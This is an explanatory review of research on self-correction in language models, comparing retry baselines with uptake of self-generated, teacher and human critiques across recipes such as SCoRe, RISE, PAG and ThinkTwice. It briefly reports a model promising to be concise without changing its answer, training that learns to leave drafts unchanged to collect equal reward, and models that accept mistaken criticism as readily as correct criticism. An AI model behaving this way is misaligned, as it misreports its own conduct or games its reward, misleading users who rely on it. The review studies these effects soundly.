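# Do models trained on self-generated feedback learn to use human critiques?

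## What is a trained corrector, and what would count as transfer to human critiques?

A corrector is a language model trained to turn a flawed draft into a better answer. Some correctors work from the draft alone, while others also read a critique, which is a written comment on what is wrong with the draft, how to fix it, or both. Language models often get most of a task right, and a corrector can build on that part instead of starting over.

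Human critiques are expensive, so developers mostly train correctors on critiques written by a model, often the same model being trained. Many users will later correct the model in their own words. Training on model-written critiques might make the model better at acting on those corrections, or only better at revising its own work.

The difference matters because people already spend much of their time with these systems correcting them. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, gathered almost 18,000 logged sessions between open-source developers and coding agents, which are models that edit files and run commands on their own. In the sessions that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users pushed back in words after roughly 46% of prompts, or 50% with interruptions included. These developers are early adopters who chose to publish their logs, so they may not resemble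 other users. Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, argue that users often already know what is needed to fix a model's rarer failures, and that the hard part is getting the model to take in that knowledge. In their example, two leading commercial models each gave a long explanation, and the user replied "be concise". One model shortened its explanation, while the other promised to keep its responses concise but left the explanation unchanged.

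### The corrector as a function

A corrector is a function that takes a task x, a draft y0 and a critique f and returns a revision y1. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a more exact description is a probability distribution over revisions. Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sequences by Learning to Self-Correct*, write it as p(y | y0, x, f(y0)), the chance of each possible revision y given the draft, the task and the feedback on that draft. Here f can be a sentence, an error trace from a compiler or nothing at all. The drafter and the corrector can be different models. Their small corrector raised the score of GPT-3 Instruct, a far larger OpenAI model, from 36.8% to 45.0% on grade-school maths problems, though it only had to work on the drafts that were wrong.

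In one example from *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), the task is to summarise the setting of a short story about a quiet king. The story's last line reveals that the king is a character in Minecraft, but the draft summary places the story in a medieval kingdom. The critique, one sentence long, is that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game. The revision places the story in "a medieval kingdom in the video game Minecraft" and keeps almost everything else.

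### Who writes the critique

The model can write the critique itself, using only the task and the draft. Such self-generated feedback adds no outside information, but it can still help because the model may catch on a second reading what it missed on the first.

A privileged teacher is a model that writes critiques with access to something the corrector lacks, such as the right answer or the results of hidden tests. Klissarov and colleagues build one without a stronger model. Their teacher can be a copy of the student that reads the reference solution and is instructed to guide the student without revealing the answer. In similar earlier work, Welleck and colleagues had GPT-3 read the correct program and write hints such as "subtract 3". Their corrector solved 81.8% of a set of arithmetic problems with the hints and 74.3% without. Because the hints drew on the answer key at test time as well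 as in training, the result gives a rough idea of how much good feedback might help, but little evidence of how well the corrector would work for a user.

The labels in this literature can mislead. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses "self-generated" for comments that a model writes on its own wrong answers while seeing the correct answer. The model is then a privileged teacher, even though it is also the student. "Synthetic feedback" is the wider term for any critique from a model or a fill-in template, whoever wrote the draft.

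A human critique, as the term is used here, is a comment in ordinary language that a person makes about an output. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of feedback in text generation, treats human feedback more broadly, as a function from an input and one or more outputs to a judgement, which may be a score, a ranking or such a comment. Unlike a score, a comment can explain where the fault lies and what to do about it. The survey acknowledges that a single function is a simplification, because two people can give contradictory feedback on the same output. People also differ in what they know. An expert reviewer may have the right answer, while an ordinary user may know only that the draft is not what they wanted. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), Scheurer, Campos and colleagues hired annotators to read model-written summaries of Reddit posts and describe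 the most important shortcoming of each, in whatever form they liked.

### Finding an error and acting on one

Correcting a draft takes two skills, finding the error and fixing it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested these skills separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions to puzzles such as sorting words alphabetically, marked the first mistake in each, and asked five models to locate it. The best model, GPT-4, located it correctly 52.9% of the time, on puzzles where annotators without special expertise almost always agreed. When the researchers supplied the location, the model being tested fixed many of the wrong solutions and broke few of the correct ones.

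Those models are from 2023, and the percentages are long out of date, but *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that newer models still struggled to locate the first wrong step in a maths solution, even when given a reference solution.

Models can also fail to fix an error after it has been pointed out. Scheurer and colleagues tested this by giving models a sentence with up to ten offensive words and naming up to three to remove, so the models did not have to find the errors themselves. The largest GPT-3 model produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, and the next largest did so 8.2% of the time. Jiang and colleagues found a milder form of this weakness in much stronger models. A teacher with the correct answers commented on wrong attempts for up to ten rounds, but models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet generally levelled off below the score they would have reached if they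 had incorporated all of the feedback.

Finding an error and fixing it are separate skills, so training on self-generated feedback may not automatically help a model use human critiques. The training exercises both skills at once, and the model's improvement could come entirely from getting better at finding errors. That would be of little use to a person who has already found the error and only wants it fixed.

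### Uptake and the retry baseline

Let A_s(m) be the score of model m after it revises with feedback from source s, where s is none, self, teacher or human. The score can be the percentage of tasks the model gets right. A_none is the retry baseline: the model tries again with no critique. Saunders and colleagues trained their models on both versions of the job, calling revision with a critique "conditional refinement" and revision without one "direct refinement". Uptake is the difference between the two scores:

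U_s(m) = A_s(m) − A_none(m)

Unless the gain from retrying alone is subtracted, it can be mistaken for good use of feedback. Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) measured how large this error can be in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* They gave thirteen openly available models up to ten attempts at each problem in Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics problems. On average, the models solved about 23% of the problems at the first attempt. Further attempts raised this to 43.9% without critiques, 48.6% with the models' own critiques, and 60.5% with comments from the best available teacher for each model. The teachers had no answer key. Uptake, the gain beyond retrying alone, was therefore 4.7 points for self-generated feedback and 16.6 for the best teacher. If they had compared only first and last scores, they would have attributed gains of about 25 and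 37 points to the feedback. Uptake can also be negative. GPT-OSS-120B, one of the larger models, reached 67.8% by retrying without critiques but only 61.5% with its own critiques.

The baseline has to match the revision in everything except the critique, and researchers differ on what that requires. Cupiał and colleagues use a checker that ends the exercise once an answer is right, so a model asked to retry without a critique can still infer that its last answer was wrong. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) compare repair with fresh drafts at an equal budget. For GPT-4 on a set of programming problems, ten drafts with one repair each did 5% better than 20 fresh drafts, but two drafts with ten repairs each did 3% worse than 22 fresh drafts.

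Olausson and colleagues also collected human critiques from 16 participants, who commented on 40 failing programs. GPT-4's repairs passed the tests 33.3% of the time with its own critiques and 52.6% of the time with the human ones. Neither uptake is known, because the comparison has no score for repair without a critique. But the baseline cancels out when one uptake is subtracted from the other, so U_human − U_self equals A_human − A_self, and uptake was 19.3 points higher for human critiques than for GPT-4's own. The experiment used a single fixed model, so it could not show whether training GPT-4 on its own critiques would have changed that difference.

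A question about training needs the same measurements before and after it:

Effect of training on uptake = U_s(trained) − U_s(base)

Transfer to human critiques is this effect for s = human, in a model trained on self-generated or synthetic critiques. It is positive when the gain from training is larger with human critiques than on retry alone. Measuring it therefore requires four scores, with and without human critiques for both the base model and the trained model.

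### An invented example

The figures below are invented. They describe a base model and two ways its training might have turned out.

| Invented figures | Base model | Trained model, outcome A | Trained model, outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on retry, no critique | 40 | 52 | 52 |
| Score with human critiques | 60 | 70 | 64 |
| Uptake, in points | 20 | 18 | 12 |
| Failures left after retry | 60 | 48 | 48 |
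| Uptake as a share of those failures | 33% | 37.5% | 25% |

Under outcome A, the score with human critiques rises by 10 points and the retry score rises by 12. Uptake therefore falls from 20 points to 18, so the effect of training on uptake is −2 points. A developer who looked only at the score with human critiques would wrongly conclude that the model had become easier to correct.

Points are hard on a strong model, though. The base model left 60 failures in every 100 tasks for a critique to repair, and the trained model left only 48. Dividing uptake by the failures that remain after retry gives

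Share recovered = U_s(m) / (100 − A_none(m))

and by this measure the trained model has improved, from 33% to 37.5%. With these retry scores the two measures disagree whenever the trained model scores between 68 and 72 with human critiques. Above 72 both rise. Below 68 both fall, as they do under outcome B, where the final score of 64 is still four points better than the base model's.

Both measures are biased. Uptake in points has less room to rise as the retry score climbs. The share is a fair comparison only if the remaining failures are as easy to repair as the ones training removed, but training probably removes the easy ones first, which would make the trained model look worse at using critiques than it is. A rise in both measures is the safest evidence of transfer. Outcome A is a small loss in points but a gain as a share, so I would not build much on it.

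Published figures also depend on the choice of denominator. Cupiał and colleagues report a "normalized gain" that resembles the share above, but it counts all improvement since the first attempt and divides it by the failures on that attempt. On their Omni-MATH averages, retrying without a critique would score 27% by that formula.

### Three possible answers

Using feedback might be one general skill. If so, we would see full transfer, with uptake of human critiques rising about as much as uptake of the critiques the model trained on.

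Transfer might instead be partial and depend on how closely a person's critiques resemble the training ones. A feedback shift is a difference in style, content or reliability between the training critiques and the person's. For example, a model trained on detailed comments from a teacher with the answer key may later receive a vague comment such as "this feels off", or one that is confident but wrong. Training might then increase uptake of careful expert reviews but leave uptake of terse or wrong comments unchanged, or even reduce it.

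Training may also improve only self-revision. In that case, the retry score rises and raises the score with human critiques, while uptake of those critiques stays the same or falls. Full transfer can also raise the score with human critiques, so distinguishing the two requires a retry baseline.

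## What does training on its own feedback teach a model?

Researchers train models on their own feedback in two main ways. Some give the model a standard instruction to revise each draft, without a critique. Others have the model critique its draft and then revise it. Only the second method gives the model practice in reading comments on its work, and even then the reward mostly depends on whether the answers are right, not on whether the model used the critique.

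### Trying again without a critique

The best-known recipe of this kind is SCoRe, which Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) of Google DeepMind introduced in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a checker scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Under SCoRe, the model writes a solution to a problem. It then reads the problem and its solution again, along with a fixed instruction that begins "There might be an error in the solution above", and writes only a new solution. The instruction is the same whether the first solution is right or wrong, and the model never writes or receives a critique.

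In one of their examples, the task is to find the remainder when (n+2)(n+4)(n+6) is divided by 7, given that n leaves a remainder of 2. The first solution correctly reaches 4 × 6 × 8 = 192 but gives the remainder as 1. The second solution replaces the 8 with its remainder, 1, before multiplying, which gives 24 and the correct answer, 3.

The checker gives each solution 1 point if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second solution also earns a bonus:

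bonus = α × (r2 − r1)

Here r1 and r2 are the points for the first and second solutions, and Kumar and colleagues set α to 10. The second attempt therefore scores 11 points if it corrects a wrong solution and 1 if it keeps a right one. It scores 0 if both solutions are wrong, and −10 if it changes a right solution to a wrong one.

SCoRe includes the bonus because plain reinforcement learning over two attempts did not teach the model to correct itself. On the training problems, a model can score equally well by improving its draft or by writing the best draft it can and leaving it alone. The model learned to leave its draft alone, so both attempts got better but the gap between them did not grow. The SCoRe paper calls this failure behaviour collapse. SCoRe also has an opening stage that trains the second attempt while keeping the first close to what the original model would have written.

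In supervised training, the model copied example corrections of drafts it had written before the training. Afterward, it was better at correcting those drafts but worse at correcting the new ones it wrote.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash originally fell from 52.6% on its first attempt to 41.4% on its second, because it made right solutions wrong much more often than it corrected wrong ones. After SCoRe training, it rose from 60.0% to 64.4%. The change between attempts improved by 15.6 points. Of these, 14.4 came from spoiling fewer right solutions and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong ones, though there were also fewer wrong ones left to correct. On HumanEval, a set of Python problems, most of Gemini 1.0 Pro's improvement came instead from correcting more wrong solutions, which accounted for 7.3 of the 9.2 points.

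The score on this second attempt is the retry baseline. SCoRe raised it by 23 points on MATH, so training would show transfer to human critiques only if it raised the score with those critiques by more than 23 points.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had published a similar method, RISE, a few months earlier in *Recursive Introspection*. The model reads the problem, its earlier attempts and a fixed message like "this response is not correct, please introspect and correct your answer", then writes another attempt. To make training data, the researchers either ask a stronger model for a better attempt or sample 16 from the model itself and keep the best. They then train the model to copy these attempts, giving more weight to the ones that score well. The design allows outside feedback such as compiler messages, but the maths experiments use only the fixed message.

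At test time the model makes five attempts, whether or not the earlier ones were right, and the answer is chosen by majority vote. Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, was trained with a stronger model's help and rose from 37.3% on its first attempt to 55.0% after five on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. It improved less when trained using only its own attempts. Llama 3 8B reached 73.8% after five attempts in sequence, but a vote over five separate first attempts reached 80.7%.

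Newer work has made this kind of training simpler. *ThinkTwice* (Jiao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) alternates between training a model to solve problems and training it to review its own solutions. In the review step, the model reads the problem, one of its solutions and a general instruction to review and improve it. Both steps use the same reward, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no bonus for fixing a wrong solution. Early in training, the review step mostly fixed wrong solutions. Later, when there were fewer of those, it mostly kept right solutions and made them shorter.

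### Writing a critique first

*Teaching Language Models to Self-Improve by Learning from Language Feedback* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-stage method called Self-Refinement Tuning. In the first stage, a small open model, Tulu 2 7B, answered general requests. A stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, wrote the first critiques. It listed each answer's weaknesses, suggested improvements, gave a score out of ten and wrote a better version. It had no answer key, so it relied on its own ability to judge the answers.

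The model in training reads only the request and learns to write the whole sequence of draft, critique and revision. Training raises the probability of that sequence, which splits into three parts:

log P(y0, f, y1 | x) = log P(y0 | x) + log P(f | x, y0) + log P(y1 | x, y0, f)

The first two parts train the model to write drafts and critiques. The last part trains it to revise a draft when given a critique, using about 22,000 examples.

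In the second stage, the model works alone to draft an answer to a new request, criticise it, revise it and score both versions. Hu and colleagues kept about 63,000 pairs in which the model scored the revision higher than the draft. They then trained the model with direct preference optimisation, which makes a preferred text (here, the revision) more likely and a rejected one (the draft) less likely. The pairs don't include the critique, so this stage teaches the model to write the better answer straight away, not to use a critique.

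The answers improved in both stages. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a model judges answers to general requests against GPT-4 Turbo's, the 70B version won 9.6% of comparisons before training, 20.2% after the first stage and 25.8% after the second. Its answers also became about 70% longer, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this may have influenced the result.

The model's critiques did not improve along with its answers. For the 13B version, the second stage raised the win rate from 12.6% to 15.9%, but the share of cases in which the model's scores agreed with a person's choice between two answers fell from 72.2% to 68.9%. That test had only 500 comparisons, so chance may explain some of the drop, but agreement fell further for the 7B version, from 74.4% to 68.2%. The human choices served only to check the scores, and nobody gave the model a critique written by a person.

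*PAG* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) directly rewards the model's judgement of its own work. The model writes a check of its answer to a problem, ending in a verdict. If it judges the answer wrong, it reads the check and writes a new answer. It gets a point for each right answer and each right verdict, plus a bonus like SCoRe's for fixing a wrong answer. Rewards for a later step do not count towards an earlier one, so the check gets no extra reward for leading to a good revision. A correct verdict therefore gets the same reward whether the explanation is vague or precise.

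In *ReflexiCoder* (2026), Jiang, Shen and colleagues train a model to write a program, a reflection on its faults and a corrected program, all in one output. Outputs in the wrong format get no reward. The rest are rewarded for a final program that passes all the tests, for improvement from one version to the next, and for using few rounds. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, the score rose from 37.75% to 54.12%. But the trained model scored 52.21% even without the prompt that triggers reflection, so it achieved about 88% of the gain in a single attempt. It could also solve about 95% of the 164 HumanEval problems without reflecting, yet with the prompt it wrote exactly one reflection on every problem, which looks more like a fixed routine than a response to faults.

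Training can also reward a critique based on the revision it leads to. *Critique-RL* (Xi et al., 2026) does this in its second stage and reports gains of 9.02% on familiar kinds of task and 5.70% on unfamiliar ones for a 7B model. But this trains the model to write critiques, while a user who gives feedback needs a model that can use them to revise its work.

### Where the gains appear

The table compares first answers with revised ones, before and after training. The tests and scoring rules differ, so the rows don't rank the methods. For example, ThinkTwice counts a problem as solved if at least one of four attempts is right, while RISE takes a vote over five attempts.

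| Recipe, model and test | First answer, % | Revised answer, % | Gain from revising, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCoRe, Gemini 1.5 Flash, MATH | 52.6 → 60.0 | 41.4 → 64.4 | −11.2 → +4.4 |
| SCoRe, Gemini 1.0 Pro, HumanEval | 53.7 → 52.4 | 56.7 → 64.6 | +3.0 → +12.2 |
| RISE on its own data, Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 45.3 → 65.6 | 52.5 → 73.8 | +7.2 → +8.2 |
| PAG, Qwen2.5 1.5B, MATH500 | 53.2 → 62.2 | 52.4 → 65.2 | −0.8 → +3.0 |
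| ThinkTwice, Qwen3 4B, five maths tests | 56.0 → 65.6 | 64.1 → 71.9 | +8.1 → +6.3 |

With RISE, PAG and ThinkTwice, most of the improvement is in the first answer. After ThinkTwice training, the model gains less from revising than it did before, though its final score is much higher. SCoRe, which gives a bonus specifically for corrections, is the exception, but its result may depend on the model. When Jiang, Xiong and colleagues rebuilt SCoRe for Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, it scored 63.9%, compared with 64.0% for plain two-attempt training and 62.4% for ordinary reinforcement learning with no practice in revising.

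Practice in revising can improve a model's first answer even when the reward covers only the revision. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) trains a model to write code that reproduces a chart. One phase of training adjusts only the second attempt, yet the first attempt improves too. A better first attempt is not evidence that the model has become easier to correct.

Some researchers aim to make critiques unnecessary. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) observe in *ICRL* that a critique can lead a model to the right answer, but the model may fail on the same question once the critique is removed. They train a solver and a critic together so that the solver learns to succeed without critiques. If this worked perfectly, the retry score would rise to match the score under self-critique, and uptake of self-generated feedback would fall to zero.

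The main experiments on these recipes do not give the trained model outside critiques. The closest tests give it another model's drafts to revise. SCoRe raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's score on repairing faulty programs by PaLM 2, an older Google model, from 47.3% to 60.6%. Jiao and colleagues had each of their trained models revise every other model's solutions, and the ThinkTwice model did best whichever model had written the draft. So the skill is not limited to the model's own mistakes, but in both tests the model had to find the fault without help.

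A model that repairs another model's programs well can still fail to improve its own. One of the supervised models that Kumar and colleagues tested repaired 59.8% of PaLM 2's programs, almost as many as SCoRe did. But when it revised its own HumanEval programs, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%. If skill at repairing another model's drafts doesn't carry over to a model's own drafts, it may not carry over to using a person's comments either.

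### The argument from missing information

There is a more general reason to doubt that self-generated feedback prepares a model for human critiques. Let y* be the right answer. A model writes a self-critique f from the task x and the draft y0, with perhaps some randomness in the wording. Anyone who already has the task and the draft therefore learns nothing more about the right answer from the critique:

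P(y* | x, y0, f) = P(y* | x, y0)

This follows from Bayes' rule, which gives

P(y* | x, y0, f) = P(y* | x, y0) × P(f | x, y0, y*) / P(f | x, y0)

The model wrote the critique f without seeing the right answer y*, so for a given task and draft, the probability of f does not depend on y*. The two probabilities in the fraction are therefore equal and cancel out.

Suppose half the people who ask for a summary want a short one and half want a detailed one, and the model drafts a detailed one. The model may write "too long" under its own draft, but it has no information about which kind this user wants. Obeying the comment pleases half the users, and ignoring it pleases the other half. But when a user writes "too long", only obeying the comment pleases that user.

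So training on self-critiques can succeed while the model learns to ignore them. For an ideal reasoner, the best strategy that skips the critique earns as much reward, on average, as the best strategy that reads it. A human critique breaks the equality because the person knows something that is not in the task or the draft. To use it, the corrector has to let someone else's comment change its view of what the answer should be, and the reward in self-generated training gives it no reason to learn that. (A privileged teacher's critiques break it too.)

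The new information the model receives during this training comes from the checker. The checker's verdicts change the model's weights even if the critique doesn't convey them. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) draws the same lesson from earlier work on self-correction, identifying feedback on outcomes as what makes it effective.

The problem is clearest when the model lacks a fact. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, points out that feedback from inside the model cannot identify information the model does not have. Qu and colleagues accept this limit for RISE. They expect their training to encourage made-up answers on questions of knowledge, because earlier attempts would only give the model more misleading patterns to learn.

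However, the equation proves less about maths and code than it seems to. A maths problem determines its own answer, so someone with unlimited time to think could work it out and would learn nothing about it from any critique, including a human one. Real models still benefit from comments on such problems. In the code-repair experiment by Olausson and colleagues, GPT-4 made much better use of human critiques than of its own, although the task description and the tests were the same in both cases. The people mostly contributed thinking that the model had failed to do. On tasks like these, a human critique can be better than a self-critique without adding information about the answer. When the answer depends on what the user wants, a human critique can also supply information that the task description lacks.

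### The reply from limited computation

Defenders of self-generated feedback can build on that last point, because a real model does a limited amount of computation for each word it writes. Writing a critique gives it more computation before it writes a revision, much as a person might work out a sum on paper. The critique adds no information for an ideal reasoner, but it can change what the model is able to work out.

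Qu and colleagues make a similar argument about repeated attempts. A model that can't solve a problem in one step may be able to solve it through a series of attempts that each build on the last. They compare this to image generators that start from noise and refine the picture in stages. In their experiments, five attempts in sequence solved a significant share of the problems that a much larger number of separate first attempts had all missed. That is hard to explain if the sequence only gives the model more chances to get lucky.

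Their argument covers drafts as well as critiques, so it does not show that the critique itself helps. The best evidence for that comes from Hu and colleagues, who removed the critiques from their first-stage training data but kept the drafts and revisions. The 13B model's win rate against GPT-3.5 fell from 88.7% to 83.6%, slightly below the 84.2% it reached when trained on the revisions alone. Writing a draft first therefore helped only when a critique came between the draft and the revision. But GPT-4 Turbo wrote those critiques, and some of the benefit may come from its better knowledge of what a good answer looks like. In the retry comparison by Cupiał and colleagues, critiques that a model wrote unaided had a modest average benefit over trying again.

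Training on its own feedback also gives a model practice in turning critiques into edits. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a draft gives the wrong size for the Pacific Ocean, the critique points to an inaccuracy about the size, and the revision changes the figure. A user who spotted the mistake might write a similar comment, so this practice may also help the model use human critiques.

This part of the reply holds only for recipes in which the model reads critiques that vary with the draft, such as the first stage of Self-Refinement Tuning, PAG and ReflexiCoder. SCoRe, RISE and ThinkTwice put the same words after every draft, so the model can't learn from them that different comments call for different edits. It might still learn to preserve the good parts of a draft, which would help a user too, but it would preserve them equally well on a plain retry.

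Training a model on one skill does not always improve another. *Critique-Coder* (2025) found that a model trained only to judge programs was worse at writing them than a model trained in the ordinary way. Combining the two kinds of training worked best, beating ordinary training by 2.4 points on LiveCodeBench. Training can also teach the wrong habit. In *ReCrit* (2026), which trains models to reconsider answers to scientific questions, supervised training made a model more likely to change its answers without teaching it when a change was right. Such a model might look very responsive to users' correct criticism, but it would accept mistaken criticism just as readily.

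### What each side predicts

If the argument from missing information is right, training on self-generated feedback will raise a model's retry score but leave its use of human critiques unchanged or reduce it. The trained model should also do about as well when someone replaces its self-critique with one about a different draft, because it will have learned not to rely on the critique.

If the reply is right, a model should use human critiques more, but only after training in which it reads varied critiques. The increase should be largest for comments that resemble the model's own, such as a plain statement of one fault, and smaller for a remark like "this feels off". Replacing a critique with the wrong one should make the model perform worse.

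Sceptics and defenders of training on self-generated feedback disagree least about maths and code, where even a sceptic can accept that a self-critique is useful and that reward might teach the model to use it. They disagree most about requests where only the user knows what a good answer is. Sceptics expect self-generated practice to bring no benefit there, while defenders expect a model that has learned to act on its own comment that an answer is "too long" to act on the same comment from a user.

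The sceptic's case is stronger for SCoRe, RISE and ThinkTwice, because these recipes contain no critique to learn from. For the other recipes, the question is open. The equation shows only that a model could learn to ignore its critiques, and the drop that Hu and colleagues saw without critiques suggests that at least one model had come to depend on them. It would be informative to compare PAG with ThinkTwice on the same base model and the same human critiques, because both train a model to revise its own answers for a reward, but only PAG has the model read a comment first.

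## Are self-correction and acting on someone else's critique the same ability?

Models without special training in self-correction or in acting on someone else's critique often do one well but not the other. The same model may correct a mistake in a user's message but leave it in its own answer. It may also improve a great deal with another model's critiques but not at all with its own. If the two were the same ability, a model that practised on its own critiques would also get better at using a person's.

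### One error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models overlook errors in their own answers that they would correct elsewhere. In one version of the test, Tsui wrote the beginning of the model's answer, including a mistake, and let the model continue. In the other, the same mistake was in the user's message and the model wrote a fresh reply. When the question was 1 + 1, the model stopped after "The answer is 3" if those words were in its own turn, but replied that the answer was 2 if they were in the user's message.

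The blind spot compares the two scores:

Blind spot = 1 − (score with the error in the model's answer) / (score with the same error in the user's message)

The score is the share of cases in which the model reaches the right answer. A blind spot of 0 means the model scores equally well whether the error is in its own answer or in the user's message, and 1 means it never recovers from errors in its own answer. If the model never recovers from errors in the user's message either, Tsui sets the blind spot to 0, because the test then doesn't show that the model can correct such errors.

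Tsui ran the test on 14 open models that answer without first writing out a long chain of reasoning. The blind spot averaged 64.5%. The table gives the average scores behind that figure and the effect of adding "Wait" after the mistake in the model's own answer.

| Average score, % | Error in model's answer | Same error, then "Wait" | Error in user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 49.9 | 95.7 | 91.0 |
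| Grade-school maths | 18.3 | 79.6 | 88.1 |
| Competition maths | 20.0 | 50.4 | 62.0 |

Adding "Wait" cut the blind spot by 89.3%, to about 7%. The word contains no information about where the mistake is or how to fix it, so the models must already have had much of the knowledge they needed.

Every answer in the benchmark is wrong, so a model that changed its answer whenever it read "Wait" would score well without detecting any errors. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) tested for this by inserting the word after correct steps. In the base version of Qwen2.5 32B, a value changed 3.8% of the time after "Wait", the same rate as after the neutral word "Next". At least in that model, "Wait" does not cause indiscriminate changes.

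Neither version of the blind spot test contains a critique. In both, the model has to find the error unaided, and the only difference is where the error appears. The test also does not compare the model's own errors with other people's, since the model wrote the error in neither version. Tsui limits the claim to "conversational role" because the text's label and its position in the conversation change together. The benchmark shows that noticing an error depends on where it appears, but it does not measure how well a model would use a comment that pointed the error out.

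The 64.5% figure also overstates how often, in ordinary use, models miss errors they could catch. When Tsui moved models' real errors into the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Models therefore miss most of their own errors even when those errors appear in someone else's text, at least on a single try. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, give another reason for caution about inserted errors. They trained models to correct artificial mistakes, but the skill carried over poorly to mistakes the models made themselves. Even when a model caught its own error, it often repeated it.

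Reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, have little or no blind spot, and some have a slightly negative one. Most leading models now work this way.

### What causes the blind spot

Tsui traces it to training data. People who write example answers for models rarely include a mistake followed by a correction. In several widely used collections, the typical example contains no words like "Wait" or "However". In two collections used to train reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other.

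Tsui also found signs of the blind spot in the internal states of two models. A model's internal state, a long list of numbers, differs consistently depending on whether the error is in the user's message or in the model's answer. Shifting the state towards the "user's message" pattern raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on the grade-school problems from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random shift of the same size left it at 1.9%. "Wait" barely moves the state in this direction, so it seems to work differently. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), a follow-up, also concludes that the role matters most and treats "Wait" as incidental. It argues that models have a checking step but fail to treat their own reasoning as something they can comment on.

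*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* offers a mathematical explanation instead. It treats an error in the model's answer as a small disturbance to the internal state. A matrix J_t describes how the disturbance changes at step t, and the product of these matrices describes its effect over a whole answer:

F = J_1 × J_2 × … × J_T

The spectral radius of F, written ρ, is the size of its largest eigenvalue. It is roughly the factor by which each application of F stretches a disturbance when F is applied repeatedly. Disturbances die away if ρ is below 1, but some persist or grow if it is 1 or more, and the theory holds that the model then becomes as confident in the error as in the truth. The central theorem is that a blind spot exists exactly when ρ ≥ 1. According to the theory, an error in the user's message does not cause a blind spot because it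 enters as ordinary input that the model can evaluate from outside.

The measurements seem to fit. Two ordinary language models had estimated ρ values of 1.31 and 1.22 and blind spots above 60%, while two reasoning models had estimated values of 0.81 and 0.74 and blind spots below 10%. But the two pairs also differ in how developers trained them, and any quantity that separates ordinary from reasoning models would fit just as well.

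A more basic problem is that the theory treats one error in Tsui's experiment as a disturbance and the other as input, even though the model reads both as text and generated neither. The theory therefore explains a difference that does not exist in the experiment.

It also struggles with "Wait". The theory gives each inserted word a strength κ, the size of the push it gives to the internal state, and holds that the word works only if

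κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

When ρ is above 1, the threshold is negative, so every word should work. The paper instead calls the threshold vacuous and concludes that such a model first needs reinforcement learning to lower ρ. Yet "Wait" works on ordinary models without any training. To reproduce Tsui's result, the paper sets ρ to 0.95, which gives a threshold of 0.026, well below the estimated strength of "Wait" (0.243). But at 0.95 the theory predicts no blind spot for the word to remove. The proof also contradicts the theorem, because its algebra requires κ to be below the threshold and the theorem requires it to be above.

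Finally, the paper credits reinforcement learning with removing the blind spot, but Tsui removed about three-quarters of it in Llama 3.1 8B by training the model to imitate 5,306 worked examples that included corrections. Tsui's account of why the same sentence gets a different response in a different turn has better support, because Tsui changed the proposed causes and the behaviour changed with them. The spectral radius may still be a useful measure of how errors spread through an answer.

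### Thirteen students and thirteen teachers

Cupiał and colleagues tested critiques in experiments published in June 2026, using Omni-MATH and three other task sets. The thirteen models came from four families and had between 1 billion and 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Every model served as both student and teacher, which gave 169 pairs for each task set. After each wrong attempt, the teacher described the most important mistake without giving the answer, and the student revised. When a model taught itself, its comments counted as self-feedback.

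| Score after up to ten attempts, % | Retry alone | Own critiques | Best teacher | Uptake of own critiques | Uptake of best teacher's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH, olympiad maths | 43.9 | 48.6 | 60.5 | 4.7 | 16.6 |
| Codeforces, programming contests | 52.8 | 57.0 | 68.7 | 4.2 | 15.9 |
| BBEH Linguini, language puzzles | 12.0 | 12.6 | 21.6 | 0.6 | 9.6 |
| ARC-AGI1, grid puzzles | 18.2 | 26.9 | 33.2 | 8.7 | 15.0 |

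On all four task sets, the best teacher's critiques helped far more than the model's own, but some of the figures overstate the benefit of feedback. On Codeforces and ARC-AGI1, whoever wrote the critique also saw test results or a report on what was wrong with the grid, so even a model's own critiques contained outside information. On ARC-AGI1, Gemma4 31B's first attempts, made before it had read any feedback, solved about 10% of the puzzles in the retry run and about 53% in the self-feedback run. Leaving that model out lowers uptake of self-generated critiques from 8.7 points to about 5, and uptake of the best teacher's from 15 to about 12. The best teacher is also whichever one did best with each student on these same problems, which favours pairings that did well by chance.

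Individual models differ in ways the averages don't show. On Omni-MATH, Llama 8B scored 24.6% by retrying, 20.7% with its own critiques and 51.8% with its best teacher's. It could use good critiques well, but its own made it slightly worse. Qwen3.5 9B rose from 34.4% to 62.9% with its own critiques and gained only another five points from its best teacher's. GPT-OSS-120B did worse with its own critiques than by retrying, and the best teacher's critiques raised it only 1.9 points above its retry score.

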